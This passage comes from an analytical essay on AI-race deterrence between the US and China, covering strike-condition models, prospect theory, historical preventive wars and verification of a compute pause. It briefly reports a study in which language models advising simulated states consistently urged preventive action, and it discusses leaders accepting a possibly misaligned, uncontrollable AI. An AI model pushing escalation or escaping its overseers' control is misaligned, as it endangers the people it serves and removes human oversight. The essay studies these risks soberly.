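2. China therefore sabotages or attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
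3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

The chance of all three is about 25%. Delaney doesn't work out the other possibilities, but his numbers imply the following.

| What happens | Chance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% | American dominance, if China is wrong |
| China expects it but fails to delay the United States by six months | 28% | American dominance |
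| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 17% | War, or a race that continues under attack |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% | A slowdown, and perhaps a deal |

On these numbers, China is much more likely to do too little than to provoke a war. But the estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

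### Whether Chinese leaders would expect to lose

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would give the US a large enough lead, since China is only months behind and could steal American models. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a few months could be decisive once AI does all the research by itself. They disagree mainly about the speed of takeoff.

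Critics also doubt that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little persuading to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them. That makes an attack possible, but political leaders would need far more conviction to order one than analysts need to plan it. Chinese leaders don't seem to have that conviction in late 2026, so MAIM probably isn't restraining anyone yet.

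### Choosing a moment to act

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AIs. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so the leader can creep towards the line without ever clearly crossing it. Events in 2026 support him, since the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic can't be pinned to a single day.

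Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Small acts of sabotage could also warn the leader that it was getting close to a red line. But the comparison is imperfect, because a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a company might drift into fully automated research for commercial reasons while its government barely noticed.

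Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without inspections. He would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor. Both powers would then have to give up some useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

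### How long the damage lasts

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that this was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres. The AI Futures Project had imagined an Iranian attack on an American data centre in the Emirates, but not until December 2027.

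Amazon had set up its sites to back each other up, but the attack disabled two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates at once, so the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Two months later the damaged regions still couldn't support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

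A similar delay might be enough to help China. In the earlier example, the leader won outright if its lead exceeded three months. The American lead is four to nine months, so a six-month delay would cut it to three months or less if China's work continued. But the leader would then start to pull away again, as it does after a theft, because it has more computing power.

Damage that only delays the leader therefore lowers s, the chance that a strike stops it. Let h be the chance that an attack shuts down the leader's programme, and k the chance that the leader then never regains a winning lead. Then

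s = h × k.

The baseline of s = 0.6 could come from an 80% chance of shutting down the programme and a 75% chance that the effect lasts. If the chance of a lasting effect were below 31%, s would fall below its flip point of 0.25, and the laggard would hold back even though it was confident of hitting its targets.

The attacker could plan to attack again whenever the leader rebuilt, but each attack would add to its total cost, c. Three attacks at the baseline cost of 0.1 each would raise c to 0.3, above its flip point of 0.24.

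How fast the leader recovers from an attack depends on what survives. Abecassis points out that developers can go back to the last good version of a model. Copies of the weights fit on a few drives, and the researchers still know their methods. Chips are harder to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

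Doubt about whether a model has been sabotaged might last longer than physical damage. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model during training, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, where it would most need the model to gain a decisive advantage.

### One target or hundreds

A leader can also make an attack less likely to work by spreading its chips across more sites. Suppose the leader has five times the laggard's computing power, as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027* after the American labs merge. The laggard must destroy at least four fifths of it to catch up. Suppose also that an attack has a 70% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, and that the damage is permanent.

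| Equal-sized sites | Sites the attack must destroy | Chance of success (s) | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | Strikes |
| 5 | 4 | 53% | Strikes |
| 20 | 16 | 24% | Holds back |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects an attacker to face hundreds of targets, which would make success even less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat. They also expect any serious defence to take so much time and effort that a company would lose its competitive position. So a leader could disperse its data centres, but may put this off in a close race.

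### What an attack costs

The cost of an attack, c, depends mostly on how the victim responds. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack would be more dangerous. According to Delaney's review, China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States could be sure were conventionally armed, so Washington might treat a conventional attack as a nuclear one.

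It is also hard to attack only AI. Kahn reports that the American armed forces use the same commercial data centres as banks and delivery apps. The victim might therefore see an attempt to stop AI research as an attempt to blind its army. Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should build AI data centres in remote places, away from other critical infrastructure, so that rivals could sabotage them with fewer deaths and less risk of escalation.

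The table compares three options for a laggard with its other numbers at baseline. The values of s and c are again only illustrations.

| Option | s | c | Gain compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and covert sabotage | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Missile strike, limited retaliation | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.14 |
| Missile strike, heavy retaliation | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

If the laggard expects heavy retaliation, its best choice is sabotage that will probably fail. Similarly, in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotage each other's projects, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in the exercises he had seen so far, though he says his sample is small.

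Sabotage is least risky for the attacker when nobody can trace it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because sabotage disables a project whoever carries it out. But the victim still has to decide whom to punish. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't otherwise compete. If Russia attacked and Washington blamed China, the two leading powers could end up in a war neither had planned.

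### Why the leader might not back down

Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage. He also thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably agree to limit its own. But giving way might look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, because it did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

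Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic objection from researchers at RAND. A leader that stops loses its programme, but so does a leader that the laggard attacks successfully, so it might as well carry on and hope. The model agrees. With the other numbers at their baseline, a leader under attack can expect a share of

0.9 − 0.4s

before counting war damage. Under a mutual halt it can expect 0.5. Even if the strike were certain to work (s = 1), being attacked would be no worse than stopping, apart from the war damage. At s = 0.9 the leader prefers to stop if it expects the war to cost it more than 0.04. At the baseline of 0.6 the war has to cost it more than 0.16, and at 0.25 more than 0.30.

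Abecassis also distinguishes denial, which makes the bid likely to fail, from punishment, which would leave the leader worse off even if the bid succeeded. He thinks sabotage can't achieve denial, so MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets other than AI projects, which are more likely to lead to a wider war. With the model's numbers, even very effective sabotage must be combined with some punishment. But the model leaves out the leader's fear of losing control of its AI, which could make it willing to stop under the threat of much milder punishment.

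Hendrycks and Khoja say that threats would be useful even against a leader determined to race. The leader would have to spend resources on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The laggard might gain time, but it would also have more reason to attack.

### When the threat brings a deal, and when it brings war

The ability to stop the leader can produce either ending, depending on how long the laggard expects to keep it.

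Suppose the laggard will always be able to attack, with a 60% chance of success and a loss of 0.1 from the attack itself. If the leader agrees to halt, the laggard can believe the promise because it can still attack if the leader breaks it. This threat solves the commitment problem that ruins most bargains with a rising power. If the leader fears war enough to prefer halting, each side can expect half of the future.

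Suppose the leader is dispersing its data centres, so that a strike in a year's time would have only a 20% chance of working. The left side of the strike condition, b(sv − t) > c, is 0.24 today but will be 0.08 next year, below the cost of 0.1. The leader could then break any agreement without fear of attack. A laggard that foresees this attacks now, although its chance of success today is the same as in the peaceful case.

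Mazarr's main fear about MAIM is that each side would watch the other for signs that time was running out, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. He and two colleagues call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, he argues that neither side had to go first, because both could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence, similarly warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

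The two camps therefore give opposite advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and defend its AI, and wants both powers to formally promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

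Timing could settle much of this dispute. If Chinese leaders put b at only 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.03 and they have no reason to attack, even if they know that s is about to fall. The United States could therefore protect its data centres in 2026 or 2027 with little risk of war, whereas the same work during a takeoff could provoke an attack. At any time, though, protection makes a deal less likely if the United States offers nothing in return, because it removes China's means of enforcing the deal.

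### The Pentagon's plan in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the White House asks in August 2027 for a plan in which the United States, the leader, would attack China's data centres as a last resort. The Americans would have few targets to hit, because 60% of China's AI computing power is in one zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. If research speed is proportional to computing power, losing the zone would cut China's research speed to 40% of its former level. But an attack beside a nuclear power plant would be very hard to pass off as limited.

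The United States never carries out the plan. In October, OpenBrain researchers and executives who oppose a slowdown argue that stopping the Chinese project would probably take such an attack, which seems extreme and unlikely. In the slowdown ending, American hacking slows the Chinese company DeepCent by about 25% and later by 40%. A slowdown of that size wouldn't stop DeepCent, but it could decide the race. If the two projects started level and were otherwise equally fast, a 40% slowdown would put DeepCent three months behind after seven and a half months.

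The plan could cause a war even if the United States never carried it out. Suppose Chinese leaders learned of it and thought there was an even chance that the United States would attack even if they waited, and that such a war would harm them as much as one they started. Waiting would then avoid only half the expected harm of war, so the extra harm from attacking first would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. They would attack once b exceeded one sixth instead of one third.

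### War over Taiwan

Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan in the same month, but their target is TSMC, which makes most of America's AI chips. China could hope to hold back American AI this way without firing at the United States itself.

However, it is a slow way to stop the leader, because it would cut off new chips but leave existing ones running. At that point in the scenario, American companies together have seven times China's computing power, and OpenBrain alone has twice China's. If America got no new chips and China's computing power doubled every year, China would need one year to match OpenBrain and nearly three to match the American companies combined. In a fast takeoff, the race would be over before then, so s would be low. In a slow takeoff, the United States could lose its lead if it lost Taiwan's chips.

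A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post about such a war, argues that if both countries had about the same computing power, neither would have a lead that let it slow down to work on safety when its AI turned out to be misaligned. An invasion that prevented American dominance could therefore make loss of control more likely.

China also has reasons to want Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. If an invasion set it back 0.15 but gaining the island was worth 0.05 to it, the net loss would be only 0.1. Fear of American AI could then lead China to start a war it had already been considering. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China is preparing to invade anyway.

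A war over Taiwan that began for other reasons could also spread to data centres. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres only after the United States had started bombing Iran, when holding back would no longer have kept the peace. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. China would by then already be suffering most of the losses that c measures. If attacking the data centres added only 0.03 to those losses, an 8% chance of stopping the American programme would make it worthwhile, instead of the 25% needed in peacetime.

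## How much risk leaders accept when power is shifting

Two Chinese leaders could agree on every number in the strike condition and still disagree about whether to attack. The condition weights each outcome only by its probability, so a 60% chance of keeping half of the future counts the same as a certainty of keeping 30% of it. People rarely treat the two as equal, and which one they choose depends partly on what they think they are about to lose.

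### War, unsafe AI and staying in power

Leaders can be bold about one danger and cautious about another, though scenarios often make them simply bold or cautious. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American government never carries out its plan to attack Chinese data centres, yet the committee votes to keep using an AI that may be misaligned. The same people avoid a war but accept a risk of losing control of the AI. How far leaders will go to stay in power is another separate question.

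*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of how fear of defeat can lead leaders to accept an unsafe AI. Military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, while refusing carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a fight for survival, they may accept the 10% risk of human extinction.

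Whether leaders should use the autonomous weapons depends on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat. If the weapons eliminated a 99% chance of defeat but carried a 10% chance of extinction, leaders would use them unless they thought extinction was at least about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). If the weapons cut the chance of defeat by only 30 percentage points, leaders who thought extinction was more than three times as bad would refuse them. A leader who thought the two were equally bad would accept almost any risk of extinction to avoid defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

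States that are falling behind may be the most tempted to take risks. Rendall and colleagues think automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. If several states are racing, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all of them.

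A ruler may also care more about staying in power than about his country's losses. Suppose the ruler of the lagging state would lose power if the other side won the race, whether or not there was a war. With the baseline numbers, waiting gives him a 20% chance of staying in power. A strike raises it to 68%, because the other side then wins only if it was going to win anyway (80%) and the strike fails (40%). So however many of his people the war killed, he would gain from a strike unless the war itself was more than about 70% likely to remove him from power.

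An elected leader may instead have reason to put off a war. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, points out that leaders bear the political consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He adds that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war.

### How people gamble to avoid a loss

According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but take risks to avoid losses.

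In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money. The students took the riskier option in 87% of choices where the chance of losing was 50% or more, but in only 10% of choices where the chance of winning was that high. By the experiment's estimates, a sure loss of $100 feels about as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, which is an average loss of $128.

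The theory expresses the pain of a loss as

pain = λ × loss^0.88,

where λ is the extra weight that people give to losses over gains. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a loss less than doubles the pain. Somebody who is sure to lose a lot therefore has a reason to risk losing even more for a chance of losing little.

To apply this to the laggard, measure its losses from v, the half of the future it expects if nobody wins the race. Suppose first that its defeat is certain (b = 1) and that American promises are worthless. If it waits, it loses 0.5. If it strikes, it has a 60% chance of losing only the cost of the war, c, and a 40% chance of losing 0.5 + c. Since every outcome is a loss, λ appears in every term and drops out. The highest cost the laggard would tolerate satisfies

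0.6 × c^0.88 + 0.4 × (0.5 + c)^0.88 = 0.5^0.88.

The answer is c = 0.307. Without the exponent it would be 0.30, so the urge to gamble makes very little difference.

If defeat is only 80% likely, waiting is also a gamble, with one chance in five of losing nothing. The equation becomes

0.68 × c^0.88 + 0.32 × (0.5 + c)^0.88 = 0.8 × 0.5^0.88,

and c comes to about 0.236, slightly below the 0.24 of the ordinary strike condition. Here prospect theory makes the laggard a little more patient.

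### When "probably" becomes "certainly"

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, but give a certainty its full weight. By their formula, people treat an 80% chance of a loss as if it were about 67%. Adding these weights to the calculation changes the result much more than the exponent did.

| How leaders judge the risk | Highest tolerable cost, defeat 80% likely | Highest tolerable cost, defeat certain |
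|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strike condition | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| With the exponent of 0.88 | 0.236 | 0.307 |
| With the exponent and the probability weights | 0.16 | 0.31 |

In the last row, leaders who see defeat as certain rather than likely will accept nearly twice the cost of war. If war would cost them 0.2, this change in belief is enough to make them attack. At the baseline cost of 0.1, they attack in every case in the table, so their attitude to risk affects whether they attack only when the expected cost of war is neither low nor high.

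National security officials seem prone to overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially likely to believe things that turned out to be false. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the bias was consistent across civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and foreigners. The study doesn't cover Chinese officials, but the general public shares the bias, so there is little reason to think Chinese officials are free of it. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, which makes training one of the easier ways to reduce the risk of war.

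The risk leaders accept also depends on their reference point. Chinese leaders who regard half of the future as theirs will see American dominance as a loss. If they had instead resigned themselves to it, their reference point would be zero, so a successful strike would bring a gain and a failed one a loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25, the highest cost they would tolerate when defeat was certain would then fall from 0.31 to about 0.19.

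That figure depends on how much people dislike losses. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists more recent estimates, most of them lower. One review of 17 studies put λ at 1.31, which would raise the tolerable cost to 0.27. With either estimate, resignation makes war less likely but makes it easier for one power to dominate.

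None of these numbers comes from heads of government. The students faced small, imaginary losses and knew the exact odds. Their answers were also noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between one person's answers to the same question in different sessions. The evidence that people gamble to avoid losses is much stronger than the evidence for the exponent's value.

### Declining powers and preventive war

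Political scientists reached a similar conclusion from history. Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that shifts in the military balance are the main cause of major wars, and that strong states that expect a steep decline tend to start them. Levy is more cautious. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), he traces the motive for preventive war to what leaders expect, including how fast their state will decline and how far behind it will end up. An AI takeoff could make leaders expect both a faster decline and a wider gap.

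In his 2011 article, Levy lists conditions that strengthen the motive for preventive war. A permanent shift in power is more dangerous than a temporary one, and a rapid shift leaves less time to find allies, build up arms or negotiate. A shift is also more dangerous when there are two great powers than when there are several. With only two, the declining state can't find an ally strong enough to protect it later, and it has less reason to fear that a third power will profit if the war exhausts it. The AI race between the United States and China is close to this two-power case.

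Some of the conditions make a preventive attack by China less likely. China is building its own chip industry, so its leaders may regard their disadvantage in AI as temporary. Levy thinks a similar expectation was critical to Britain's appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. He also notes that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones to stop them from pulling further ahead, because they would probably lose. The typical preventive attacker in this literature is a strong state that fears a challenger, so an American government worried about China catching up fits the pattern better than a Chinese government that is falling behind.

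Bismarck said that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". Levy replies that doing nothing is also a gamble, since a leader can't know how far the decline will go or what the rival will do with its strength. Based on research into how people respond to losses, he thinks preventive war is more tempting than it looks, partly because leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep what they have.

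### The decision not to bomb China's nuclear programme

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously his government explored the idea.

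In April the American military chiefs sent a list of options against China that ranged from sabotage and blockade to air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and even if it gave in and signed a nuclear test ban, it might not keep to it. The chiefs thought Soviet support could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender, but the Soviet Union wasn't interested.

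Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then asked how much a Chinese bomb would hurt the United States and what an attack would achieve, two questions nobody had studied properly. He concluded that China would remain cautious and use the bomb mainly for prestige. An attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might miss facilities the CIA hadn't found, and China could hit back at Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

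Johnson was more right about the missing facilities than he knew. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought was unfinished. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but there was no such reactor there. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon B. Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than launching an unprovoked attack alone. Johnson agreed, and China tested the bomb a month later. He was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a wider war in Asia. He could also accept the risk of waiting, because the United States expected to keep nearly all its power whatever China did. A laggard that expects to lose everything has much more to fear from waiting.

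Attitudes to risk may have mattered as well. Bundy, who now advised Lyndon Johnson, still favoured considering force. But Johnson had access to analysis that Kennedy never saw, so the change of policy doesn't prove that Johnson was more cautious than Kennedy. Burr and Richelson say that nobody will ever know what Kennedy would have done.

### Japan in 1941 and Cuba in 1962

Japan is the main exception to the rule that weaker states don't start preventive wars. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil supply, and the Japanese navy had reserves for roughly two years. Japan's leaders believed they had to seize oil in South-East Asia before the reserves ran out or give up their conquests in China. They knew American industry was far larger than their own, and some of their commanders doubted that Japan could win a long war. They attacked anyway, hoping early victories would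 persuade the Americans to accept a negotiated peace.

In Levy's account of Copeland's argument, Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline and chose war as the lesser of two evils. Prospect theory would predict this choice from people who regard a loss as certain. The case is a warning about American chip controls, which also deprive a rival of something it needs to keep up. But a shortage of advanced chips doesn't ground aircraft or keep ships in port, as a shortage of oil can, and the controls don't cut off all of China's chip supply.

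In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States faced a sudden shift in power. In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within reach of most American cities. President Kennedy's advisers thought they had days to act before the missiles were ready. Several of them wanted air strikes, but the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy blockaded the island instead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

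Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In the earlier example, the laggard loses 0.05 in a contained strike and 0.45 in a wider war. If Kennedy's odds are applied to the wider war, c is about 0.18 at one in three and 0.25 at even odds. The flip point is 0.24, so the laggard would attack at the lower end of Kennedy's range but hold back at the higher end.

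But Kennedy accepted those odds for a blockade rather than a strike, and a blockade left room for a bargain. Leaders can also run a much larger risk than they have agreed to. American intelligence had missed the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces already had in Cuba, so Kennedy didn't know the full danger.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran wasn't building one, though it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Trump rejected their judgement.

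By attacking Iran, Israel and the United States risked missile strikes on Israeli cities and American bases, and a disruption of the world's oil supply. They had reason to think they could bear these risks, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, earlier Israeli attacks had weakened its air defences, and its ally Hezbollah was too weak to help. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but its only direct retaliation against the United States was an attack on a base in Qatar, which it gave warning of in advance. A ceasefire followed two days after the American strikes.

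Levy names three things that matter when a state considers such a strike: how the target will respond, how much damage the strike will do, and how soon the target can rebuild. The first two favoured an attack on Iran, but the third was doubtful because inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Iran's mild response in 2025 was also a poor guide to its next one. By March 2026 the United States was bombing Iran again, and this time Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

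Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. These strikes show that governments will use force over a technology that might shift the balance of power. But neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States both can, so the strikes give little evidence about whether one nuclear power would attack another for the same reason. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but never attacked them.

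### What the famous cases leave out

Historians study crises in which leaders attacked or nearly did, so their cases make declining powers look more violent than they are. Levy points out that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a war. The United States also let the Soviet Union acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and no rival bombed any of them to prevent it. To estimate how often decline leads to war, a researcher would also have to count all the peaceful shifts in power.

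Even the violent cases had several causes. Levy says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. Japan was already fighting in China, and Israel and Iran had been enemies for decades. These four cases therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of war between the United States and China. They are more useful for showing what leaders asked before deciding and what they got wrong.

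### What can be known about Trump, Xi and their successors

Levy notes that leaders' personalities and willingness to take risks often affect how they balance such uncertainties, but are hard to measure even in a single historical case. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis instead compared the biographies of more than two thousand leaders in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), and found that those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were especially likely to start conflicts. Xi, who was an officer on the staff of China's Central Military Commission around 1980, fits this description, while Trump never served. But a tendency found across so many leaders is only weak evidence of how any one leader will act.

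Past behaviour is more informative if the situation was similar. Trump has shown that he will bomb a country that has no nuclear weapons when he expects to lose little. He has mostly bargained with China, and he has never had to choose between a war with a nuclear power and Chinese dominance. He has dismissed warnings about AI, but he seems to think the risk of losing control of it is small, so this doesn't show that he would accept a high risk. He might become more careful if he changed his mind.

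Xi has built military bases on artificial islands and sent ships and aircraft to surround Taiwan in exercises, but he hasn't started a war. China last fought a major one in 1979. His apparent caution made sense for most of his rule, because Chinese leaders could expect their country to be stronger in ten years. If an AI takeoff in America reversed that expectation, he would face losses instead of gains, and his patience might not last. Tversky and Kahneman found no general tendency to seek or avoid risk among the students they studied, so caution in one situation doesn't guarantee it in another.

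Public statements may reveal little about how much risk leaders will accept. In 1988 Bundy described the discussions about attacking China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but declassified files later showed that officials had drawn up plans for air attacks. Anyone judging Trump or Xi in late 2026 has less evidence than historians studying 1963 had before those files were released.

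Leaders may also take advice from AI, and nobody knows whether it would make them more or less willing to take risks. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game where power was shifting, the models argued for acting before the balance moved. But *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models facing losses in geopolitical scenarios almost never chose to escalate, although they chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time in a scenario about a championship. The wording of a question could therefore change the advice a leader gets.

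The current leaders may not be the ones who face the decision. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, who has no term limit, is 73. A successor could read the same intelligence reports and draw the opposite conclusion. In the 1960s, the American government went from calling a Chinese nuclear bomb intolerable to deciding it could accept one, within two years and after one change of president.

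## What would make a deal hold

An American president who promised restraint to China might be out of office by the time the promise mattered, so a deal can't depend on one leader's word. Both governments have to be better off keeping the deal than breaking it, whoever is in charge.

The laggard strikes when b(sv − t) > c, and a deal can prevent this by lowering b or raising t. If both powers stop developing more capable AI and can check that the other has stopped, b falls because neither can win while the race is halted. If the race continues but the leader guarantees the loser a share of what follows, t rises. With the other numbers at baseline, the laggard holds back once b falls to one third or t rises to 0.175.

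### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe a trust dilemma, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma because each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs made racing alone equal to mutual restraint, but Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worse.

Their reason is that the winner has to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own political system. The political system is at risk because whoever could overpower every foreign state could also overpower the citizens at home.

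Suppose a state racing alone is sure to finish first, has an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers, and is left with nothing if it fails at any of them. It then has a 51% chance of the whole future, barely better than half of the future for certain. With a 75% chance at each, its chance of getting past all three is 42%, and it would do better to hold back if its rival did too.

The danger at home is the weakest part of this argument, because the people deciding whether to race may be the ones who would gain the power. A ruler who expected to control the AI could see that power as a benefit of winning. If we leave out the danger at home, a 75% chance of avoiding each of the other two dangers gives a 56% chance of avoiding both, and racing looks better again.

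Even a state that prefers mutual restraint may be afraid of holding back alone. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 0.5, racing alone at 0.4, both sides racing at 0.2, and its rival racing alone at 0. It should then hold back only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will. If it also has an 80% chance of catching a cheating rival early enough to rejoin the race and get 0.2, it needs to be only 29% sure. Good inspections can thus replace most of the trust that a deal would otherwise need.

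### What inspectors would have to check

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. States have found it easiest to verify agreements about technologies with these two traits. That describes a government project in the desert much better than it does the leading companies of 2026, which develop models, sell them and use them for research, often with the same kinds of chips.

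Few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later visit its owner to check that it was still there. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, and even small errors in the count could matter a lot. In August of *AI 2027*, when American companies have seven times China's computing power, a secret project with 5% of the American chips would have about a third as much computing power as all of China.

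Satellites can find large data centres, but inspectors would have to go inside to see whether a building contained the chips its owner had declared. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, because a few thousand chips could fit into an ordinary warehouse.

Training runs are the hardest to check, since an owner could start a forbidden one on chips that inspectors had already counted. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups. But developers also improve models by having them attempt enormous numbers of problems. Both this and running AIs that do research look much like serving customers. A pause that left commercial AI running would therefore be harder to police than one that switched most chips off, as the treaty in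 the follow-up to *AI 2027* does.

### What cheating would gain

Suppose one power stops completely while the other secretly keeps working with some of its chips. Its research speed is proportional to the number of chips it uses, and inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding the project. The cheater needs three months of progress at its old pace, the lead at which the leader won outright in the earlier example. If inspectors don't find the project in time, the cheater has the baseline 80% chance of a decisive advantage. The last column shows b for a laggard that is certain the leader will cheat.

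| Share of its chips the cheater uses | Time needed | Chance that inspectors find it first | Laggard's b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 months | More than 99% | Near 0 |
| 20% | 15 months | 79% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 6 months | 47% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 3 months | 27% | 0.58 |

The laggard can tolerate the two smaller violations but not the two larger ones, which leave b above one third. The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, because a project that uses half of a country's chips is easier to find than one that uses 5%. The top row is too optimistic if research on algorithms continues during the pause. If better algorithms doubled each chip's effective output every year, the project with 5% of the chips would need about 26 months instead of 60.

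Inspectors also need time to prove a violation after they first suspect one. METR needed 11 weeks to assess one company that was cooperating. If inspectors took as long, a cheater using all its chips would be almost finished by the time they reported.

A pause is therefore much safer before a takeoff than during one. If the pause began at the late-2026 pace of research, about twice normal, a secret project with 20% of the chips would make less than five months of normal progress in a year. If it began when research was 25 times faster than normal, the same project would make five years of normal progress in a year.

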